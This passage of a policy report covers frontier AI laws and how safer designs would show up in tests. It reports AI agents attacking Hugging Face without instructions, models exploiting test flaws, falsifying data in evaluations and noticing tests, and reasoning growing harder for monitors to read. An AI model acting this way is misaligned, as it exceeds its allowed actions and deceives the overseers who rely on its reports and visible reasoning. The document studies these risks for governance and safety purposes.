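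Illinois passed its law in May 2026, by a vote of 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law sets the same thresholds as the other two state laws and requires largely the same reports, but it is the only one of the three that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it the unredacted documents it needs, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.

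Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements and assesses its internal controls, but not how dangerous the model is. In the virus example, the auditor could check whether the developer asked the 100 questions and added the filters it had promised. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the questions were any good, or to ask any of its own. The audit should make false reports riskier, but a developer with an easy test can still pass.

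All three states also make developers report critical safety incidents, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Deception by a model during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as an incident, so incident reports can't replace reports of test results.

### Europe requires the testing itself

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws by directly requiring tests. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Beyond measuring risks, providers must also reduce the ones they find.

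A code of practice explains how a developer can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other means that it complies. Signatories assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

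The code sets conditions for a serious test, though it doesn't fix the questions or the pass mark. It recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where appropriate and secure, get a version with few or no guardrails. Access to that version matters for design because it lets evaluators see what the underlying model can do, when testing the finished product may show only that its safeguards work. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exemption gives developers a small incentive to make new models no more dangerous than earlier ones.

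Signatories send their results to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish a summary only if it would help assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn less from the European rules than from California's, although officials learn more.

Since August 2026, EU officials have been able to act on what they learn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

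The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. The same provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the clearest link in current law between a test result and a limit, but no result triggers the limit automatically because officials decide case by case.

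Officials seem likely to use these powers sparingly at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice". A shortage of staff and money may also limit enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

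### Compute and revenue decide who reports

The reporting threshold in all these laws is based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 calculations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, which the same company would reach in about 29 days.

Lawmakers use compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. But compute is a rough proxy for danger. If better methods each year halve the compute needed for a given ability, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that takes 5 × 10^25, which would fall outside the American laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update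 the definitions. In Europe, the Commission can change the criteria itself, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

The revenue threshold excludes some developers of powerful models from the most useful duties. In California, a start-up with revenue of $400 million and a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish basic facts such as the languages its model supports, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or any test results. A developer can't avoid the further duties by moving the model into a small subsidiary, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill instead combined the compute threshold with a training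 cost of more than $100 million. That test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

### Can a developer design around the boundary?

A developer can't stay under the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting training into stages, because the laws count later training as well. If the first stage uses 9 × 10^25 operations and the next uses 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

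Training one model on another's answers is a more promising way to avoid publishing test results. A developer could spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model, use its answers to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25, and release only the smaller one. The state definitions don't explicitly include the compute used to produce training data, so on a plain reading the developer wouldn't have to publish test results for the released model. It would still have to give the state a confidential summary of the risks from using the large model internally. The EU act closes part of this gap because its preamble counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

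The EU AI Act has a different gap, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A developer might therefore avoid duties under the act by keeping a powerful model for its own researchers instead of releasing it. Moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't avoid those duties, because the act covers anyone who sells a model in the EU.

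Third, developers could shift compute from training to use. Some models give better answers when they reason for longer, and none of these thresholds counts the compute spent on answering. Developers already have commercial reasons for this shift. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. SB 53's threshold probably doesn't explain that choice, because OpenAI released GPT-5 before the bill became law and extra training in reasoning had become a better use of its money. If a developer made a similar choice today, it would be harder to tell whether the threshold had influenced it.

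One way to detect avoidance would be to look for a cluster of models just below 10^26 operations, as Sallee and Slemrod did with cars just above a fuel-economy cut-off. Carmakers had to publish their ratings, but SB 53 doesn't make developers publish their training compute. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, plots estimates for models from 2020 to 2025 against the California threshold, but outside estimates like these are too rough to reveal such a cluster. An error of a factor of two could make a model that used 7 × 10^25 operations appear at 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold.

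### What Congress and Anthropic's chief executive propose

The main federal proposal is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 2026. It would keep the 10^26 threshold and require developers to publish their risk assessments and results. Its stricter duties would depend on spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer would have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds would be $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The $50 million revenue threshold would bring in many companies that the state laws miss, but not a heavily funded laboratory that sells almost nothing.

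The bill would require yearly compliance audits of large developers, as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, this verifier would judge whether the developer's testing and safeguards were adequate, meaning that they left a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The verifier could therefore fault a virus test for being too easy, even if the developer had followed its own framework exactly.

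If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No state law now provides for limiting a model because of a test result before the model is finished. One weakness of the bill is that officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although more efficient training would be a reason to lower it.

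A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals with incidents rather than with tests of what a model could do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stronger federal powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan, an outline for legislation, includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators placed inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

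### From measuring to limiting

| Rule | What must the developer test? | Who sees the results? | What could restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023–2025) | No fixed tests | Commerce Department | Nothing in the order |
| California SB 53 | What its own framework specifies | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use | The developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California |
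| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California, with compliance audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks, by state-of-the-art methods | Mainly the AI Office | The Commission, after its own evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | What its framework specifies, with a licensed verifier for the largest developers | The public and the Commerce Department | An emergency order, even during development |
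| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Risks, with outside testing | Outside evaluators | A government block on training |

The state laws require public disclosure and leave each developer to set its own limit, while in Europe officials already impose limits. Developers also have good reason to expect further limits. Legislatures in California and New York have passed bills that would have banned unreasonably risky releases, and the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan would extend to training. If AI designs change in the next few years, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of the reports from the effect of expected limits, as they did with the low-carbon patents of 2008, because the two arrived together.

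## Which AI designs would be safer, and would capability tests show it?

A reporting law can steer AI developers towards safer designs only if those designs visibly improve the reported results. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, but several of the safer designs that researchers propose would barely change its abilities. Removing hazardous material from the training data lowers some scores, but keeping a model's reasoning in text that people can read may not change them, even though it makes the model easier to supervise.

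### How a test produces a result

Testers can't ask a model to start an epidemic, so they score it on harmless stand-in tasks and compare the result with a threshold.

WMDP-Bio is a widely used multiple-choice biology test. Experts wrote its questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. One question is which of four gene-delivery viruses works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing gets about 25 percent.

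A model can score well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing without knowing the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They trained their own ordinary model only until it reached 50 percent, four points higher. To measure knowledge more reliably, they used two harder versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Even a perfect score on either version would show only factual knowledge and would not establish that the model could guide someone through laboratory work.

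Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The model issues commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes or reaches its limit of up to 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words). In ten attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack three times. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

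With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The UK AI Security Institute points out that these networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. A success therefore shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network.

Later models are much stronger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14 percent of easy challenges, 15 percent of medium ones and 17 percent of hard ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded at 63, 30 and 39 percent. Neither solved any of the most difficult "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge is for a model.

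The developer then has to decide whether such results cross its threshold, which is usually described in words rather than set as a number. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical cyber level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". No percentage translates directly into "many" or "hardened", so people have to judge. OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, concluded that Astra had reached it.

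### What safeguards hide

A model's test results can differ greatly depending on whether testers leave its safeguards on. If a model answers 85 of 100 virology questions correctly and its developer then adds a filter that blocks 80 of the questions, the finished product can answer at most 20. The underlying model hasn't changed, so a thief who copied it without the filter would still get all 85 correct answers.

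Test results with safeguards on help estimate what an ordinary customer could do. Results with safeguards off are more useful for a law meant to change designs, because a developer can't improve them by adding a filter. OpenAI ran several of Astra's safety tests without the finished product's protections, and said that the jailbreak tests therefore measured only one layer of its defences.

Even with the filters off, a model may still refuse dangerous requests because its developers trained it to, and a model that refuses every question scores zero however much it knows. To measure what the model can do, testers have to get round the refusals or obtain a version without that training.

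### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training text keeps that knowledge out of the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of terms common in papers on the subject. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then restore harmless documents.

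In the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. In the final stage, they used the classifier for only one of two versions of the model. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the options, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models (training them further). Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. This attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, though, so a well-funded attacker could try much harder.

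The experiment also shows why a single score can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics. The two methods did about equally well on the ordinary tests, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering remained as effective as before. A law that required only the first score would not have distinguished filtering, a design change, from a more fragile safeguard.

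But filtering has a serious weakness. When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text could often read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding the text.

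It is also uncertain how well the result would hold for the largest models, which may piece together missing facts from related ones. The 8 percent of documents that the filter removed must include legitimate biology that vaccine researchers would want a model to be trained on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such material in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

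An ordinary capability score rewards this design most clearly, but probably only in fields like biology, where the danger depends on specialised facts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute sees cyberattack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would probably do little to weaken a model that can find flaws because it understands code. To lower its cyberattack score much, a developer might have to make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

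### Keeping the reasoning in readable text

Before answering a hard question, most leading models write working notes in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. A person or another AI model can check these notes for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why the notes may reflect the model's actual reasoning.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, networks that pass information up through a stack of layers and then write one token. Information cannot move back down the stack within a pass, so if a problem takes more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it on the next pass. It could in principle write in a private code, but it learned to write from human text, so people can usually understand what it writes.

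This argument applies only to tasks that need long reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may write its thoughts down out of habit, and further training could remove the habit. A model can also write harmless-looking reasoning while doing the reasoning that matters inside the network. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend reading the chain of thought as an additional layer of safety, and warn that an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

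Even so, reading models' reasoning has been useful. Models that exploit flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" while doing so. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. A policy expert told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

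Other network structures would let a model reason for longer without writing. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into words. A looped Transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token.

Astra uses some looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how AI models work, thinks the alarm is exaggerated. He points out that a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, already runs the same 22 layers twice, so it resembles an ordinary model with 44 layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* agrees that looping of this kind allows only a bounded amount of hidden reasoning, but considers it a step towards more opaque designs. Several experts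 told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

Astra's reasoning is harder to supervise than earlier models' reasoning. OpenAI asked its models to follow odd instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When the models' reasoning was of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out incriminating parts. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks it can do with little written reasoning.

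It is unclear how far the looping is responsible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the network don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the public evidence is consistent with the network playing a significant role in the wider decline. Two months after Astra's release, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that several causes act together. Some changes to the network, and better text prediction in general, help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Training by reward and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write.

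If so, keeping the ordinary Transformer will slow the loss of readable reasoning but may not prevent it. The problem also affects more than one design. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's tests.

Readable reasoning also costs money. Kahn reports that in some studies looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. At those rates, a developer that avoided loops to keep reasoning readable would need two to ten times as much computing. The results may not carry over to the largest models, but even a 50 percent saving would be a strong commercial incentive to use loops.

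Long reasoning also takes more compute, because the model has to generate every word. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained an open model from OpenAI to reason more briefly. An AI judge rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning behind the answer) and legibility (whether a person can follow it). With the training, the combined score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

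The researchers then trained the model again, this time rewarding reasoning that made its answer easier to predict. This recovered 56 percent of the lost score while keeping 80 percent of the saving in length. On a competition mathematics test, though, it recovered only 24 percent. Developers seem able to restore some readability by giving up some of the saving in length, but the trade-off varies with the task.

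A capability test would measure almost none of this. Two models that complete 22 steps of the simulated attack get the same score, even if only one writes out its plan. If testers give both the same computing budget, the one that writes out its plan may look less capable because its reasoning uses more of the budget, but a lower score would hardly show that its design is safer to supervise.

### Predicting without pursuing goals

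Most current models can act as agents, choosing actions to achieve a result. The worry is that an agent pursuing almost any goal may find it useful to deceive people or gain power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable an answer is, without trying to achieve a result.

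The difference lies mainly in what the training rewards. Suppose a company rewards an agent whenever a customer buys something. If misleading customers raises sales, the training will favour misleading them. The company would instead reward a predictor for accurately estimating how many customers buy, so the training would not favour high sales over low ones.

Even so, a prediction can affect the outcome. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accurate predictions might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on real-world interactions, or restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the prediction.

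The case for this design is mostly theoretical, with no results comparable to those for filtered data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to build safety in from the start depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. A company that switched would give up part of what it has learned from developing the current design, the same disadvantage a late entrant faces in Arthur's model. The loss in performance is hard to estimate.

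Critics doubt that such a system could compete, because customers want AI that writes and runs programs, searches for information and adapts to what it finds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a predictor could use tools if it used them only to make its current answer more accurate and its training didn't reward it for using them to steer the world. The safety argument is weakest for full agents, the kind of product that companies are most eager to sell. The paper doesn't cover how to design one, and it warns that training the predictor on the consequences of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

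A good predictor should score as high on a biology test as any other model, since its purpose is to answer factual questions. The score would be fair evidence of misuse risk, because a malicious user could ask the same questions. The test would not measure whether the system itself pursues a harmful goal, which is the danger the design is supposed to reduce.

A simulated cyberattack would give a different result. A system that only answers questions can't issue commands, so it would complete no steps on its own. But a tester could write a short program that repeatedly asks the system which command is most likely to work and then runs that command. Together, the system and the program might do quite well, so whether the design looks safe would depend on whether the test's rules allow such a program.

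### Narrow models in place of general ones

A developer could also build separate models for separate jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A model that lacks one of these should be easier to control. For example, a system built only to read medical scans may read them better than a doctor, but it can't plan a cyberattack.

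*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is mainly about policing, adds that narrow tools are easier to check. They have a bounded task, known data and measurable results, and decades of experience have shown how to deploy them safely. A tester can check a number-plate reader by showing it 10,000 plates, but no equivalent set of test cases exists for a general assistant that officers might use for anything from summarising a statement to assessing a suspect.

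Narrow models can be excellent at the tasks they are built for. In a 2020 blind contest to predict the shapes of proteins, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. But a general model can take on a new task within hours, while someone has to build each narrow one. The paper on policing accepts that this will often be impossible because the data don't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high.

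A narrow model is not necessarily safe, either. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 candidates, including some known nerve agents. A model that only writes software could be similarly dangerous, because skill at cyberattacks closely tracks skill at programming. People can also combine several limited models, and the Singapore Consensus notes that requests that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

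Narrow models would score very low on most capability tests outside their own field. A low score could mean that a model is safe, or only that the test doesn't fit it. The drug model would have scored nothing on WMDP-Bio because it couldn't read the questions. A law that used one standard test for every model would have missed the danger, and a law that let the developer choose the test would have worked only if somebody had thought of the right one.

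### Measures that could register a safer design

The table shows how each design would probably affect the two kinds of capability score and two kinds of measure that developers could report alongside them. O'Brien and colleagues measured how filtering affected biology scores, but most of the other entries are predictions based on how the designs work.

| Design | Biology questions | Simulated cyberattack | Readability of reasoning | Goal-seeking |
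|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Lower, even after fine-tuning | Probably little change | No change | No change |
| Readable reasoning | No change | No change, or lower on a fixed budget | Better | No change, but easier to detect |
| Predictor without goals | Probably no change | Lower, unless someone adds tools | Uncertain | Better, if the theory is right |
| Narrow model | Lower outside its field | Lower, unless it can program | Often impossible to measure | Probably better |

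As a simple addition, evaluators could run the same dangerous-capability test with and without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need to know which dangerous abilities a model keeps when it can't write out its reasoning. Suppose two models each complete 22 steps of a cyberattack with written reasoning, but without it one completes 2 and the other 15. Their ordinary scores are the same, but the second model can do far more without leaving any reasoning for people to read.

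Researchers already measure this ability on harmless tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures how long a human would need for the tasks that a model can do without written reasoning, and finds that this length has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI's system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that Astra may have increased this length about tenfold, an increase that would take more than three years at the usual pace.

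Developers can also measure how well a monitor works. OpenAI gives a second model Astra's reasoning and asks it what Astra did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour and clears 90 percent of innocent cases scores 72 percent. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases.

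By this measure, Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, largely because Astra wrote less and left out more of the evidence. A monitor given only Astra's actions did better than before, but one given everything generally did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra would have looked safer in a report that included only the flags and more dangerous in one that included only the monitor's score.

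These scores require a finished model, by which time the main design choices are behind the developer. Redwood Research proposes a measure that a developer can calculate before training starts. It counts the longest chain of operations that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For an ordinary Transformer, this hidden depth is roughly:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *n* + 17)

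Here *L* is the number of layers, *h* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and *n* is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all its layers twice would double that to 10,320. If it used latent reasoning for 1,000 steps before writing anything, the depth would be about 5 million. Redwood Research found no open model with ordinary written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, so the measure clearly separates latent reasoning from current designs but separates looping much less clearly.

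Hidden depth is an appealing measure to report because it describes the design itself, and a developer can't lower it by adding a filter. But it doesn't reflect training that makes written reasoning less honest or harder to follow, which may be a large part of Astra's problem. It can also give misleading comparisons between unusual networks. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, since the operations that raise the figure do very little computing.

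Developers agree to some extent that readability deserves reporting. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to publish monitorability results and to document any decision to use a network without readable reasoning. When critics questioned Astra's design, Constantin pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki had co-written that paper. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how both the network and the training method affect monitorability.

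The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends preferring networks that need written reasoning, all else being equal. But it doesn't recommend publishing the reasoning, because developers might then train models to write what the public wants to read. A regulator could avoid some of that incentive by requiring scores and leaving the text private. Developers could still train a model to get high scores from the judge that produces them, so the scores would need to be checked against what the model actually did.

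Goal-seeking is harder to measure. The closest available tests are for deception and sabotage. For OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 0.17 percent of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 percent of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at one high effort setting, Astra mentioned in 41 percent of samples that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

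Such rates depend on tuning as well as design. OpenAI reduced them in a general-purpose agent without building anything like Scientist AI. A developer could instead report whether it trained a model on the results of the model's own actions, and for which tasks. That would distinguish a predictor from an agent even if both behaved perfectly in tests.

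## How have AI developers responded to dangerous-capability tests so far?

Since early 2025, the largest AI developers have responded to worrying results on dangerous-capability tests by adding safeguards, delaying releases and limiting who can use a model. A few developers have removed hazardous material from training data, mostly for models that anyone can download. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model's architecture because of such results. The earliest responses came before any of today's reporting laws applied. The results that prompted these responses are often hard to compare, partly because new models quickly become too capable for the tests to measure and partly because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

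### Filters and security in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an early case. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then voluntary, called for stronger protections once a model might seriously help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also applied if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below that threshold, so the company could act without proof of danger.

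In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, although it hadn't determined whether the model needed them. In one of its trials, small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet.

Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that read each exchange as it happens and block dangerous help with such weapons. It also tightened its security to stop thieves from copying Claude Opus 4. One of its more than 100 security measures limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying a 2-terabyte model file would take more than two days, which gives staff time to notice. These measures did not remove any of the model's knowledge.

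OpenAI and Google responded similarly. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level in similar tests.

### Withholding a model

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview and restricted them to defensive work. It did so because the model could, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Many of the partners maintain important software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair flaws before attackers got hold of a similar model. It committed $100 million in usage credits to the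 programme.

They may have had little time for repairs. By early May, The Decoder reported, the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also includes an estimate that leading downloadable models match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, a downloadable model with Mythos Preview's cyber skills would appear between August and November 2026. A company can allow months for repairs by withholding a model, but it can't stop others from releasing models with the same skills.

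The decision didn't lead Anthropic to build less dangerous models either. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists further gains in cybersecurity and biology, the abilities that had caused concern, for the successors Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The test results changed who could use the models, since Anthropic also restricted these two to vetted organisations.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI combined a delay with safeguards and restricted access. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened web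 browser and, separately, taken full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Ordinary customers got a version with filters and with monitors that can stop a task midway, while a small group of testers got access to the advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests probably overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI used prompts written to defeat its earlier models.

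Refusal training is closer to a design change than a filter is, because it changes the model itself. But later tests without Astra's cyber safeguards confirmed that the ability was still there.

A break-in seems to have interrupted OpenAI's training more than any test score did. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It also held back certain larger runs until it had set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

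### Which of these actions did the law require?

| Date | Test result | Main response | Reporting laws that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help with biological weapons | Filters and security | None |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might do the same | Filters and monitoring | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview exploits unknown software flaws | Selected partners only | SB 53; EU duties, not yet enforceable |
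| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical cyber level | Delay, safeguards and restricted access | SB 53; EU duties, enforceable since 2 August |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the same level | Tighter safeguards and more vetting | As above |

The first two responses came after the American reporting order had ended and before the European duties began, so they were voluntary. But the companies knew that legislators in Europe, California and New York were working on rules, and may have wanted to show that voluntary policies were enough, much as American manufacturers promised to cut toxic releases before the first figures came out.

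Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a clearer case of a company doing more than it had to. SB 53 was in force, but it mainly enforces a developer's own framework, and Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision.

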